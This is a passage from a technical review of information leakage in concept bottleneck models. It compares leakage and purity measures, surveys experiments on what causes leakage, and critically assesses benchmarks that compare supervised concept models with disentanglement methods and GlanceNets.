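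The result makes CTL the best of the three measures at predicting how ordinary CBMs respond to interventions, but it doesn't show that CTL is the best measure of purity. The intervention score and CTL both concern task accuracy, while OIS was not meant to detect information about the task. The models for each dataset also differed mainly in λ and in whether they used probabilities or logits, so any quantity that changes steadily with these two settings would correlate with the intervention score to some degree.

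Interventions are also an imperfect standard for leakage. Parisini and colleagues regard a poor response to interventions as proof of leakage, but they don't think a good response rules it out. They found concept embedding models with severe leakage and an intervention score near zero. Espinosa Zarlenga also lists several architectures that pass on extra information by design and still respond well to interventions. The hand-made codes are the only test here in which the researchers knew the true amount of interconcept leakage, and nobody in these studies ran CTL or ICL on them.

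### Counting only what the labels lack

CTL can miss leakage when a representation loses some information and gains other information. A conditional measure avoids this, because it starts from someone who already knows the true labels and asks how much the representations add. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define leakage this way, with C and Ĉ standing for all the true and all the predicted concepts:

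I(Y; Ĉ | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | Ĉ, C).

For a single concept, the conditional measure is never smaller than the difference inside CTL, since

I(Y; ĉ | c) = I(Y; ĉ, c) − I(Y; c) ≥ I(Y; ĉ) − I(Y; c).

The estimate compares two classifiers. One predicts the task label from the true concepts alone, and the other predicts it from the true and predicted concepts together. The estimate is the first classifier's average cross-entropy loss minus the second's.

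Makonnen and colleagues tested the method on artificial data in which they controlled how many input features fed the true concepts and how many fed the leak. They constructed the "predicted" concepts by formula instead of training a model, and varied the number of examples from 500 to 10,000 and the number of concepts from 50 to 200. In nearly all settings the estimate fell, as it should, when they shifted features from the leak to the concepts. Of the classifiers they tested, gradient-boosted decision trees gave the steadiest results, while a small neural network became erratic with noisy data and random forests often produced negative values.

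Although true mutual information cannot be negative, an estimate can be, because a classifier with extra inputs may overfit and do worse on new data than one without them. The researchers treat the negative values as a warning about the estimator. Their test checks only whether the estimate moves in the right direction, since they did not compare it with a known true value in bits. In a preliminary run with trained soft CBMs, the estimate fell as λ rose, which agrees with the CTL results. The researchers did not apply the method to real data.

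Because the measure conditions on all the labels at once, it can never exceed H(Y | C). For a complete concept set, such as the 112 bird attributes, it is therefore zero whatever the representations contain. If a wing unit also encoded the entire bill, the measure would not detect it. CTL would detect it if the bill helps to identify the species, and OIS would detect it in either case, provided that its small network could decode the bill information from the unit.

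The crudest measure needs only accuracy figures. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) defines leakage as surplus task accuracy, the amount by which a model beats the best possible predictor that sees only the true concepts. A model with a surplus must be getting information from elsewhere. On a set of clothing photographs with eight broad concepts such as "tops" and "shoes", a classifier given the true concepts named the garment correctly 60% of the time, while a standard CBM did so 91% of the time. The 31-point surplus is strong evidence of leakage.

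A surplus of zero is much weaker evidence of purity than a positive surplus is of leakage. On the bird dataset, the true concepts allow 100% accuracy, so no model can show a surplus. On a smile-detection task using photographs of faces, the true concepts allowed 84.5% and the CBM reached 79.3%. The CBM could have gained several points from leakage and lost more by predicting concepts wrongly. The surplus can also overstate leakage. Kalampalikis and colleagues used linear classifiers for the baseline, and if a more flexible classifier would do better with the true concepts, part of any surplus would come from the weak baseline rather than leakage.

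None of these measures tests for minimality. OIS, CTL, conditional information and surplus accuracy would all fail to detect that the wing unit in the earlier example also encodes which way the bird faces. ICL could detect this only if another unit encoded the direction too.

### When a clean score means little

All of these scores except surplus accuracy describe what the concept representations contain. A user also needs to know whether the model bases its answer on them. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) introduced a synthetic benchmark in which models sort pictures of fictional robots into two types by the shapes of their body parts. The researchers trained four architectures on a concept set that did not cover some foot shapes, and calculated CTL and ICL for each.

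| Architecture | CTL | ICL | Accuracy change with the model's own rounded answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CBM | 0.052 | 0.012 | 0.0 points |
| Concept embedding model | 0.098 | 0.024 | −18.0 points |
| Probabilistic CBM | 0.108 | 0.041 | −17.7 points |
| Energy-based CBM | 0.002 | 0.000 | −6.0 points |

Skirzyński and colleagues explain that the energy-based model scores near zero for leakage because it predicts the robot's type from the image and not from its concepts. It uses the concept values only after somebody intervenes. Its concept predictions contain hardly any extra information, but they also don't contribute to the answer that a user would want them to explain. The two leakage scores come from a single training run per architecture, so the ranking of the other three could change with another run. The explanation for the energy-based model follows from its design and doesn't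 depend on the run.

The last column reports a different kind of test, averaged over ten runs. Skirzyński and colleagues intervened by replacing each model's concept predictions with the same predictions rounded to yes or no, so no concept changed from present to absent or the reverse. If a model relied only on those yes-or-no values, its accuracy would stay the same. The figures cover only the robots that the researchers' procedure selected for intervention, those whose predicted type was most likely to change.

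The energy-based model's accuracy fell six points, so the test revealed a dependence on other information that CTL and ICL had not. The standard CBM's predicted concepts contain some extra information about the robot's type, but its accuracy did not change, which suggests that its label predictor did not use that information. However, rounding a probability of 0.6 up to 1 also removes the model's uncertainty about the concept, so leakage may not be the only cause of a loss in accuracy.

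Information can also be present in a form that the model cannot use. Skirzyński and colleagues tested whether the concept embedding model's vectors encoded the shape of robot feet that had not appeared in training. A classifier trained on the vectors of these new robots recovered whether the feet were pointed or flat at least 99% of the time. A classifier trained on the robots from the training set was right about the new ones between 30% and 90% of the time, depending on the run. The model's own label predictor had also learned only from familiar feet, and it made little use of the information. OIS trains new networks on the representations it examines, so it would count the information in full if those networks could recover it.

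For models deliberately given a second route from the image to the answer, Kalampalikis and colleagues measure reliance on the concepts directly. Their measure, concept channel importance, is the concepts' share of the model's predictive performance, based on what the concepts and the second route each contribute alone and in combination. A value near 1 means that the model relies almost entirely on its concepts, while a value near 0 means that it ignores them and that correcting a concept changes nothing. A high share does not show that the concepts are pure, since their values could still be full of leaked information, so the measure can only complement the leakage scores.

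## When do models trained on concept labels leak?

Researchers have found leakage in both sequential and joint training. The amount depends on which concepts have labels, how much information a representation can hold and how heavily the concept loss is weighted. The first experiments, from 2021, each isolated one of these conditions on a small problem.

### Encoders that never learn the task

Mahinpei and colleagues tested whether an encoder can leak information about a task it was not trained on. The task was to say whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, and the two concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". They used equal numbers of odd and even digits and left out every four and five from both the training and test images. Both concept labels were therefore "no" for every image, so a predictor given the true labels could only guess, with 50% accuracy. The researchers trained the encoder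 on the concept labels alone and then froze it. A label predictor trained on the encoder's two concept probabilities reached 69% accuracy.

A concept probability varies with the input's distance from the surface where the classifier switches from no to yes. Here that distance reflected the digit's overall shape. The "is a 4" output had a correlation of −0.72 with the images' first principal component, the direction in pixel space along which they vary most, and the "is a 5" output had a correlation of −0.67. That component alone predicts whether a digit is odd or even with 86% accuracy, so the two outputs passed on an approximate version of a quantity that happens to separate the classes.

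The test is an extreme case, because an encoder trained only on "no" labels minimizes its loss by outputting zero for every image, and a constant output leaks no information. The label predictor must have used the small differences between the encoder's outputs that remain when training stops. So leakage doesn't require an incentive from the task, but we can infer little from the 69% about concepts that do occur in the data.

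The same researchers tested that case in a second experiment. They generated points with two features, divided them among three mutually exclusive concepts, and drew a task boundary that cut across the concepts. The true concepts allowed 74.5% task accuracy. An encoder trained only on the concepts predicted 87.0% of them correctly, yet a label predictor trained on its unbounded outputs reached 95.9% on the task, close to the 99.3% of a network that used the features directly. With sigmoid outputs, the label predictor reached 89.5%. The concept labels were identical in both versions, so a good part of the leakage came from the choice of output function.

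Models can leak even when the concepts are meaningless. For images of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7, Mahinpei and colleagues defined each concept by a random plane through pixel space, with "yes" on one side and "no" on the other. The table gives the accuracy at telling odd digits from even ones, averaged over ten runs. A similar network that used the pixels directly reached 99%.

| Random concepts | Hard values | Soft values |
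|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% |
| 5 | 72.2% | 80.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 50 | 78.2% | 89.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

The gap between the columns, which grows to 14 points, is good evidence that soft values leak. The researchers also correctly conclude from the first column that hard values can encode more than intended, and that switching to them may not solve the problem. But this extra information isn't leakage, because the true labels themselves record which side of each plane an image lies on. The planes were also less arbitrary than they sound. All their coefficients were positive, so each concept roughly indicates whether the image has less than a certain amount of ink, and zeros and sixes tend to have more ink than ones and sevens.

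### Missing concepts

To study incomplete concept sets, Mahinpei and colleagues drew three independent random numbers x, y and z for each example. Each concept is whether one of the numbers is positive, and the task is to predict whether at least two are. The network receives seven features computed from the numbers, such as x + sin x, and learns the concepts and the task jointly.

Suppose only x and y have labels. When the two labels agree, they determine the answer. When they differ, which happens half the time, the answer depends on z, and a predictor with only the two labels has to guess. Such a predictor can therefore reach an accuracy of at most 75% and an AUC of at most 0.875, even if it has the true labels. A joint CBM with two soft units, trained on those two labels, reached an AUC of 0.999. The next table shows how well the labelled units in three versions of the model predicted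 each kind of concept, with λ = 0.1.

| Model | Own concept | Other labelled concepts | Unlabelled concept z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labels, three units | over 0.999 | 0.63–0.67 | none |
| Two labels, two units | 0.97–0.98 | 0.64–0.66 | 0.74–0.75 |
| Two labels, three units | over 0.999 | 0.59–0.60 | 0.68–0.69 |

Since the three concepts are independent, a pure unit would score 0.5 on every concept except its own. The units were not pure even when every concept had a label. The features determine all three labels, because x + sin x always has the same sign as x, so ambiguous inputs can't explain the impurity. The remaining explanations are the task loss and the graded values of the soft outputs.

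In the third model, the researchers added a free unit without a label, hoping it would learn the missing concept and keep it out of the other two units. Those two still predicted z with an AUC of nearly 0.7. The free unit's own AUC for z was 0.4 ± 0.4 across runs, from which the researchers conclude that it did not reliably learn z. The wide spread doesn't quite support that conclusion, because some runs must have had an AUC far below 0.5. An AUC near 0 is as informative as one near 1, since the unit still separates the two classes but with its scale reversed.

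Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, removed concepts from the other dataset in the original CBM experiments. It has 36,369 knee x-rays, each with a grade for arthritis severity and ten clinical ratings that serve as concepts. They trained each model with only one rating and compared its error with that of a predictor that received the true rating. The errors below are root mean squares, in grade points.

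| Source of the prediction | One concept (range over the ten) | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| True ratings | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |
| Independent CBM | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| Sequential CBM | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Joint CBM | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |

The joint model did almost as well with one concept as with ten. When the tenth rating was its only concept, its error was 0.44, compared with 0.80 for predictions made from the true rating, so most of the information the single unit passed on was not about the rating.

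Margeloiu and colleagues argue that the other two regimes give the encoder no incentive to learn the grade, and they describe those models' results as similar to the results from the true ratings. But for some concepts, both models did clearly better. For the sixth rating, the error was 0.70 with the true value, 0.61 with the sequential model and 0.65 with the independent model, with standard deviations between runs below 0.01. The independent model's label predictor was trained on true ratings, so the predicted ratings apparently contained information about severity that the true ones lacked. One likely source is the encoder's ability to output a value between two ratings for a borderline knee, since true ratings are whole numbers.

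### Decorrelated axes

Mahinpei and colleagues tested whether concept whitening prevents leakage. This method removes correlation between the axes of a layer and aligns some of them with concepts. They trained a whitened network to decide whether digits from 1 to 6 are below 4, aligning one axis with "is a 1" and another with "is a 2" but leaving "is a 3" without an axis. Most runs aligned only one of the two concepts well, so they reported a run in which both aligned axes had an AUC above 0.9 for their own concept. This run also passed the other purity checks that the method's inventors had proposed.

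They then trained a small convolutional network on the output of one axis at a time. From any axis, aligned or not, the network could predict any of the three concepts with over 95% accuracy. For comparison, always answering "no" to "is a 1" is correct for about 83% of the images if the six digits are equally common. Cutting the error from about 17% to under 5% takes a good deal of information that a pure axis would not have.

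This happens partly because variables with zero correlation can still depend on each other non-linearly, as a number and its square can. It also happens because an axis in an image network is a grid of values, one for each region of the image, and the standard purity checks reduce that grid to one number. An axis can have a high average only for images of the digit 1 while the pattern of values across its grid still shows the shapes of all the other digits.

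In this network, the layers after the whitened one average each grid before computing the answer, so they could use little of the information in the pattern. Its final weights were still misleading. They were 0.874 for the "is a 1" axis and 0.056 for the "is a 2" axis, although the two concepts matter equally for the task.

### Output type, capacity and backgrounds

In 2023, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used their impurity scores to test further conditions, mostly on synthetic data. CBMs that passed on logits were more impure than CBMs that passed on probabilities, and whitened axes were more impure as full grids than as single numbers. The only exception was on the drawn 3D scenes, where the niche impurity score did not separate logits from probabilities. In a toy example with three independent concepts, a logit model and a sigmoid model had nearly identical concept and task accuracy,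 but only the logit model's concept values correlated with each other.

On the toy task with three independent concepts, they also shrank either the encoder or the label predictor, keeping the other half at 128 and 64 hidden units. Impurity rose and concept accuracy fell as either half got smaller, but shrinking the encoder had a much larger effect. Some of the rise in impurity is probably not leakage, because the oracle impurity score also increases when a representation predicts its own concept less well.

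The third condition was a misleading background. The researchers took simple drawings with five independent concepts and eight classes, and gave 75% of the training images a grey background whose shade depended on the class. They trained one CBM on these images and an identical one on the originals. During training, the two models had similar concept accuracy, but the first had higher task accuracy. When tested on clean images, both still predicted the concepts accurately, but the first model's task accuracy dropped.

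In this dataset the concepts fully determine the class, so a label predictor that relied only on correct concept values would not have failed. The model's impurity scores were also higher, and Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues infer that its concept values also encoded the background shade. This explains the higher impurity, because the shade reveals the class and the class reveals several of the concepts. Testing concept accuracy on clean images would not have revealed the problem.

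### Four causes compared

Parisini and colleagues (2025) provide the most systematic evidence. They changed one condition at a time across synthetic and real datasets and measured leakage with CTL and ICL. They count one group of models as leakier than another if both its scores are clearly higher, or if one is clearly higher and the other is statistically indistinguishable.

The first cause of leakage is weak concept supervision, meaning a small λ. In one simple task, the label was "concept 1 or concept 2". With hard values, the unit for concept 1 showed one peak for yes, one for no and a small group of uncertain cases. With soft values and λ = 1, each peak began to split according to concept 2. At λ = 0.01, the distribution of values looked more like that of the task label than that of concept 1.

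Leakage levels off as λ rises, and training can fail when λ is above about 10 in these experiments. On the toy number data, only three of five runs exceeded 90% task accuracy at λ = 10, 20 or 50. On the 3D scenes, leakage in the soft models rose again to well above its minimum. Parisini and colleagues therefore recommend searching for a range of λ instead of using the largest possible value.

The second cause is a representation that can hold more information than its label. On every dataset, the least leaky logit model leaked more than the least leaky soft model. When λ was small, the two kinds leaked about equally, which suggests that the format matters only once the concept loss is strong enough to restrict what the unit does.

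The third cause is an incomplete concept set. The researchers removed concepts from each dataset and trained soft CBMs at three levels of λ. The last column of the table shows the accuracy of a label predictor trained on the true labels of the remaining concepts. With all the concepts, this accuracy was at least 99.9% on every dataset.

| Dataset | Concepts kept | Accuracy from true labels |
|---|---|---|
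| Toy number data | 2 of 3 | 78.6% |
| Drawn 2D shapes | 3 of 5 | 74.9% |
| Drawn 3D scenes | 4 of 6 | 65.5% |
| Bird photographs | 22 of 112 | 83.6% |
| Skin lesion images | 10 of 18 | 84.0% |

Models trained on the incomplete set of concepts leaked more than models trained on the full set in 14 of the 15 combinations of dataset and λ. At low λ, they kept about the same task accuracy as models with every concept, so leaked information made up for the missing labels. At high λ, their task accuracy fell. When the concept set is incomplete, a stronger concept loss therefore reduces leakage but also lowers task accuracy.

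The fourth cause is a label predictor too simple for the task. The researchers gave soft CBMs a linear label predictor and added products of concepts to the formula for the task label. Leakage rose in seven of nine combinations, and strong concept supervision generally did not offset the increase. They could not run this test on the birds or the skin lesions because a linear predictor given the true concepts is already almost perfect on those datasets.

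The result on the toy number data, one of the three datasets in this test, is doubtful. The new label is positive when c₁ + c₂ + c₃ − c₁c₂ ≥ 2. Checking all eight combinations shows that this is the same rule as c₁ + c₂ + 2c₃ ≥ 3, which a linear predictor can compute exactly. Yet a linear predictor trained on the true concepts reportedly reached only 68.7%. Either the printed formula is wrong or the predictor was badly fitted. The corresponding figures for the 2D shapes and the 3D scenes, 80.7% and 85.9%, don't raise this problem. The evidence that an overly simple label predictor causes leakage is therefore weaker than the evidence that missing concepts do.

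### Concept embedding models

Concept embedding models represent each concept by a vector, and Parisini and colleagues found three kinds of leakage in them. The first is task leakage, which the design deliberately permits. Across models and datasets, task accuracy was higher where the vectors contained more information about the task label, but it had no such relationship with concept accuracy. They also cite the original experiments with these models, in which removing up to 90% of the bird attributes left species accuracy essentially unchanged. Accuracy should have fallen if the species predictions depended mainly on the attributes.

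The second kind, interconcept leakage, increases with stronger supervision, whereas leakage in an ordinary CBM decreases. As λ rose, each vector contained more information about its own concept, but also more about the others. The leakage scores of the predicted probabilities fell, as they do in a CBM. Parisini and colleagues describe this as a transfer of leaked information from the probabilities to the vectors.

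Their measure for vectors has no baseline, so where concepts are correlated, even a pure vector would score higher as it got better at predicting its own concept. This objection doesn't apply to the drawn shapes and scenes with independent concepts.

The researchers call the third kind alignment leakage. It arises from a training technique that randomly replaces the model's predicted probability with the true value to prepare the model for interventions. For a bird with black wings, the true value selects only the "present" vector. Over many such steps, the task loss can put more information about the species into whichever vector matches the true value. Correcting a concept then improves the answer partly because it switches to the vector with more of this information, regardless of how informative wing colour itself is about the species.

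To measure this, Parisini and colleagues compared how much the matching and non-matching vectors reveal about the task. They found a clear difference on the toy number data and the bird data but none on the other three datasets, so it is evidently not a general property of these models. The difference was larger when λ was high and when training replaced probabilities more often, which supports the proposed mechanism.

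### Accurate concepts from the wrong part of the image

A model can also predict a concept correctly for the wrong reason. Margeloiu and colleagues took bird photographs whose concepts the models had predicted correctly and produced saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributes to an output. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the maps for "leg colour" missed the leg. This happened in both joint and independent models, so the task loss was not the cause. The researchers caution that saliency methods may be poorly suited to concept models.

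Changing the image and observing the prediction is a more direct test. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) define a model as respecting locality if each concept prediction depends only on the part of the input that determines the concept. They made images with a square or a triangle at each of several positions, choosing the shapes independently so that the shape at one position gave no clue about the others. Networks with three to seven layers learned the concepts perfectly. The researchers then searched for the changes outside a concept's own position that would most alter its predicted probability. The average shift was at least 0.4, and more than 0.9 in networks with seven layers.

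This is a severe test, since the search can produce images unlike anything in the training data, and ordinary image classifiers are also vulnerable to such changes. Blacking out one shape at a time gave a milder result. By that measure, a seven-layer network mostly used the right region, since covering a concept's own shape changed the prediction for that concept by 0.50, while covering another shape changed it by only 0.05.

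Models did worse on the same test with photographs. For the birds, covering the relevant body part changed a prediction by 0.113 on average, and covering an unrelated part changed it by 0.107. For everyday scenes with concepts such as "has a bowl", the figures were 0.144 and 0.095. In one bird example, the model's prediction of tail colour stayed the same after the tail was blacked out. Giving a whole species the same labels encourages this behaviour, and Raman and colleagues note that some photographs hide the tail, so the encoder has to infer its colour from the rest of the bird.

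Newer architectures did not clearly help. Concept embedding models lowered the score on the severe test from 1.0 to 0.72, which is partly why Raman and colleagues recommend them. But when the researchers covered shapes in the synthetic images, these models reacted almost equally to covering the right shape (0.38) and the wrong one (0.36), so they were less local than the ordinary CBM on that test. In *SL-CBM*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues have since designed a CBM specifically for better locality.

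Poor locality and impurity are separate faults, because purity concerns what information a concept value contains and locality concerns which part of the image it is computed from. An encoder that recognises crows by their beaks and always outputs the correct wing label is pure but not local. If an encoder uses only the wing, but its value for wing colour also varies with wing shape, it is local but impure. Both faults can occur together, as in the earlier example of birds whose wings are out of view.

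Raman and colleagues also found that leakage and locality can vary separately. On synthetic images with two shapes, the oracle impurity score stayed between 0.05 and 0.10 at every network depth, while the score on the severe locality test varied widely. Adding a direct connection from the input to the answer, which others had proposed to reduce leakage, did not improve locality.

A change that reduces one fault may worsen the other. In the 2023 capacity experiment, wider encoders were purer. Raman and colleagues also tested fully connected networks, and widening a single-layer network from 5 to 15 units raised its average locality score from 0.63 to 0.97, where higher is worse. This conflict is only a possibility, because the narrow network's results varied widely between runs and the pattern did not hold at every depth.

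## Are supervised concept models purer than disentanglement methods?

Networks trained on concept labels leak, but disentanglement methods might leak more. These methods also try to give each property its own part of a representation, mostly without using labels. According to Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, the usual assumption is that more supervision leads to purer concepts. Their 2023 benchmark was the first to test this systematically with measures of purity.

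### An earlier comparison by accuracy

Two years before that benchmark, Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Disentanglement All You Need?*, made the first systematic comparison of the two families. They argue that the families overlap because people label the factors of variation in an image as they perceive them, and factors that people perceive are concepts.

They used two computer-drawn datasets. dSprites consists of white squares, ellipses and hearts on a black background, which vary in size, rotation and position. The images in 3dshapes show a coloured solid in a room, and vary in the hues of the floor, wall and object and in the object's size, shape and orientation. The experiments covered three methods:

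- a CBM;
- concept-based model extraction (CME), which takes a network already trained on a task and reads the concepts off its hidden layers with small classifiers;
- a weakly supervised variational autoencoder, which learns from pairs of images that differ in only a few factors.

The weakly supervised autoencoder computes a code for each image in a pair, finds the parts where the two codes differ least, and replaces both values there with an average. This pushes those parts to encode what the images have in common, although the training data doesn't identify the shared factors.

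The CBM and the autoencoder each required labels for almost 40% of the training images before average concept accuracy passed 60%, though the CBM was more accurate with the same number of labels. CME needed only 500 labelled images, but its concept accuracy depended on the task. It could recover the shape in a dSprites image when the task was to name that shape. Concept accuracy fell, while task accuracy stayed high, when the task was only to tell hearts from other shapes or to apply an exclusive-or rule to shape and size. This is because training on a task does little to preserve details that the task doesn't require.

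The autoencoder instead favored properties that change many pixels, which Kazhdan and colleagues call loud, because encoding them reduces its reconstruction error the most. They made two versions of dSprites with the same number of positions, spaced far apart in one and close together in the other. When the positions were far apart, the autoencoder learned the other three concepts much worse. The change affected the CBM far less, because the concept loss does not depend on how many pixels a concept occupies.

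None of these results concerns purity. The researchers scored the autoencoder by training a separate classifier on its whole code, so a code that spread every concept over all its parts could still have scored well.

### Eight methods and two purity scores

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared eight methods. The sigmoid CBM and concept whitening were trained with concept labels. Completeness-aware concept discovery (CCD) and self-explaining neural networks (SENN) discovered concepts using only task labels. Ada-GVAE and Ada-MLVAE, weakly supervised autoencoders of the kind described above, were trained on pairs of images that shared at least one factor. A plain variational autoencoder (VAE) and a β-VAE were trained on images alone. The β-VAE multiplies the usual penalty on the code by a constant β, set here to 10.

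The images came from dSprites and 3dshapes. The researchers also used TabularToy, a version of the three-number task that Mahinpei and colleagues had used, but did not run the autoencoders on it. They turned each many-valued factor into a single yes-or-no concept. For dSprites, the five concepts were whether the shape was a square or an ellipse, whether its size was one of the three smallest, whether it was rotated by less than half a turn, whether it was in the left or right half of the image, and whether it was in the top or bottom half.

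Every dataset had one version with independent concepts and one with strongly correlated concepts. In the correlated image datasets, each value of one factor could occur with only half the values of the next. The researchers trained each method with five random seeds. They scored purity with OIS, which tests each concept's representation separately, and NIS, which tests whether a concept can still be predicted after its most correlated representations are hidden. Lower scores on both mean purer representations.

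| Method | Learns from | OIS | NIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid CBM | Concept labels | Lowest | Lowest |
| Concept whitening | Concept labels | As high as the label-free autoencoders, or higher | Lower than the autoencoders |
| CCD and SENN | Task labels | Higher than some autoencoders; CCD lower than SENN | CCD lower than SENN |
| Ada-GVAE and Ada-MLVAE | Pairs of images | Higher than the label-free autoencoders | Lower than the label-free autoencoders |
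| VAE and β-VAE | Images only | Lower than the weakly supervised autoencoders | Higher than the weakly supervised autoencoders |

The ranking was the same with and without correlated concepts. A small network could predict the task labels about equally well from every method's representations, so task accuracy would not have revealed these differences.

### What the headline rests on

According to the paper's abstract, "supervision alone may not be sufficient for pure concept representations". This is right in that supervision does not guarantee purity, as concept whitening shows. But the benchmark does not show that supervised models are generally less pure than disentanglement methods. The sigmoid CBM was the purest method on both scores, and even concept whitening did worse than the label-free autoencoders on only one.

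Whitening had the same labels as the CBM but used them differently. The CBM's concept loss penalises an output whenever it differs from its label, whether the concept is present or absent. Whitening only rotates the axes so that examples of a concept have a high average value along its axis. The values can still vary widely among those examples, and training sets no target for images without the concept. The whitened layer also had 64 axes, only five or six of which were assigned a concept. The difference between the two methods therefore reflects how a method uses labels more than how many it has.

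The headline result also rests on which supervised models the researchers compared. They left the logit CBM and the version of whitening that keeps the full grid of values out of the comparison between families, because both tended to be less pure than their counterparts. The comparison therefore used the purer form of each supervised method, and we can't tell whether a logit CBM would also have been purer than the autoencoders.

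The CBM also had the advantage of a heavily weighted concept loss in the image experiments. The weight in its joint loss was 10, whereas Koh and colleagues had used 0.01 for the birds. Parisini and colleagues later found that a heavier concept loss generally reduces leakage, so a CBM tuned for task accuracy might have had a smaller lead, or none.

### Missing information and imperfect matches

The scores for the other methods are harder to interpret because OIS also rises when a representation lacks information about its own concept. An autoencoder can therefore have a high OIS without any leakage, because it divides the image into parts that don't correspond to the chosen concepts. The researchers explain the high OIS of CCD and SENN in roughly this way, suggesting that information about each concept was spread over the whole representation.

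Missing information may also explain why weak supervision made the autoencoders worse on OIS but better on NIS. In an appendix, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues show that the full weakly supervised codes predicted the concepts less well than the full label-free codes did. They use this to explain the lower NIS, since a classifier can predict less from a code that contains less information. The missing information could also raise OIS, because each part of the code would predict its own concept less well. If so, neither result shows that weak supervision changed the amount of leakage.

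Another difficulty is that an autoencoder, unlike a CBM, has no designated unit for each concept, so the researchers had to match its parts to concepts afterwards. They did this greedily, taking the pair with the highest AUC first, then the best remaining pair, and so on. This can miss the best overall matching.

For example, suppose there are two independent concepts, wing colour and tail length, and a code with two parts. The AUCs are as follows.

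| | Wing colour | Tail length |
|---|---|---|
| Part 1 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Part 2 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

Greedy matching assigns part 1 to wing colour, which leaves tail length with a part that contains no information about it. The OIS is then 0.78, whereas the opposite matching gives 0.46 for the same code. Greedy matching can therefore exaggerate the impurity of methods without concept labels, although nobody has reported how often it did so in the benchmark.

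The yes-or-no labels could also put the autoencoders at a disadvantage. A code that accurately tracks a shape's angle is not minimal, because it contains much more than the label "less than half a turn". But OIS penalises this extra detail only when the factors are correlated, since the exact angle otherwise reveals nothing about the other concepts. In one possible version of the correlated dSprites, squares come in sizes 1 to 3 and ellipses in sizes 2 to 4, so all the squares but only two thirds of the ellipses are among the three smallest sizes. A part that distinguishes squares from ellipses therefore predicts the size concept better than the label "square or ellipse" does, and OIS counts the difference as impurity. Since the ranking was the same for independent concepts, the coarse labels can't be the main reason for it.

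The CBM came first even though the rotation concept in dSprites is a problem for it as well. Squares and ellipses look almost the same after half a turn, so the correct label is hard to tell from their images. If it were impossible to tell, the best soft output would be 0.5 for squares and ellipses, and close to 0 or 1 for hearts. The rotation unit would then contain information about another concept, whether the shape is a heart, as happened with the birds whose wings were out of view. In that case, an otherwise perfect CBM would have an OIS of about 0.22 on the version with independent concepts.

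Whitening also used a different network and larger training batches than the CBM and the autoencoders, which had similar encoders that output one number per concept. One number is enough for a yes-or-no label but awkward for an angle, which returns to its starting point after a full turn, so the autoencoders may have needed more numbers than they had. But computer-drawn images with a few known factors fit the assumptions of disentanglement methods much better than photographs do, and the autoencoders still did not beat the CBM.

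### Adding concept labels to an autoencoder

The two approaches can also be combined. *GlanceNets* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2022) trains a disentangling autoencoder on concept labels. The encoder turns an image into a code with two kinds of parts. Some represent labelled concepts, and a linear label predictor takes only these as input. The other parts, called "opaque", help to reconstruct the image but don't contribute to the prediction, so they can hold information that the concept parts should not contain.

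The training objective has four terms. It rewards accurate reconstruction, correct task predictions and correct concept predictions, and it penalises codes that stray from a reference distribution. An ordinary variational autoencoder uses the same reference distribution for every image, but a GlanceNet has one bell curve per class, centred on a typical code for that class. This makes a difference to leakage. On average, the penalty equals

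I(Z; X | Y) + a mismatch term,

where Z is the code, X is the image and Y is the class, and the mismatch term measures how far the codes of each class depart from their bell curve. The first term covers only information about the image beyond its class. Information about the class itself can be free, because the bell curves can have different centres. The penalty therefore discourages a wing unit from recording which way a bird faces, but not from recording its species, so it does not prevent task leakage.

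Marconato and colleagues compared GlanceNets with CBMs on dSprites, on pictures of objects held by a robotic arm (MPI3D), and on about 127,000 photographs of celebrities. For the celebrity photographs, they kept ten attributes that CBMs could learn well. They tested each dataset with concept labels for five different shares of the training images, from 1% to 100%, which made 15 comparisons. They measured alignment with a linear version of DCI, which fits weights between the code and the factors and scores how concentrated those weights are.

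GlanceNets had better alignment in 13 of the 15 comparisons and about the same task accuracy in 14. Their alignment was up to 15 points higher on dSprites, at least 8 points higher on MPI3D, and almost 8 points higher on the celebrity photographs when every image had labels. They had no advantage on the photographs when labels were scarce. The code for the photographs had only ten parts, one for each attribute, so the better alignment with full labels can't have come from moving information such as the background or pose into opaque parts.

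This is good evidence that the autoencoder helps give each concept one main location. It is weaker evidence of purity, because DCI hardly changed in the hand-made test where every number encoded every concept. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) identifies another weakness of such metrics. When one factor depends on another, their scores mix how predictable the factors are with how well a representation separates them. This matters most for the celebrity faces, since facial attributes tend to occur together.

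GlanceNets also have a rejection step to prevent leakage. The model rejects an image if it reconstructs it badly or if the image's code lies far from the typical code of every class. The researchers set the thresholds to accept 95% of the training images. To test this step, they trained models on handwritten fours and fives and then used the two concept values to tell whether other digits were odd or even. They present this as a replication of the experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, although that experiment excluded fours and fives from the encoder's training data instead of training it only on them.

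They defined leakage as twice the distance between accuracy and 50%, and replaced the model's answer with a random guess whenever it rejected an image. In the second test, which used dSprites, the models learned from shapes that were all in nearly the same position and then had to classify shapes by position.

| Model | Leakage, digits | Leakage, dSprites positions |
|---|---|---|
| CBM | 28% | 80% |
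| GlanceNet without rejection | About 30% | 98% |
| GlanceNet | About 2% | Negligible |

Without the rejection step, the GlanceNet leaked at least as much as the CBM. The full model rejected about 85% of the unfamiliar digits. If the other 15% had leaked as much as before, total leakage would have been 0.15 × 30%, or 4.5%, so rejection alone accounts for nearly all of the improvement. Rejection stops the model from using information in the concept values but doesn't remove that information. It also doesn't reduce leakage on familiar images. If the wing unit of a bird classifier signals an unlabelled crest on ordinary training photographs, those photographs wouldn't trigger rejection because they are familiar.

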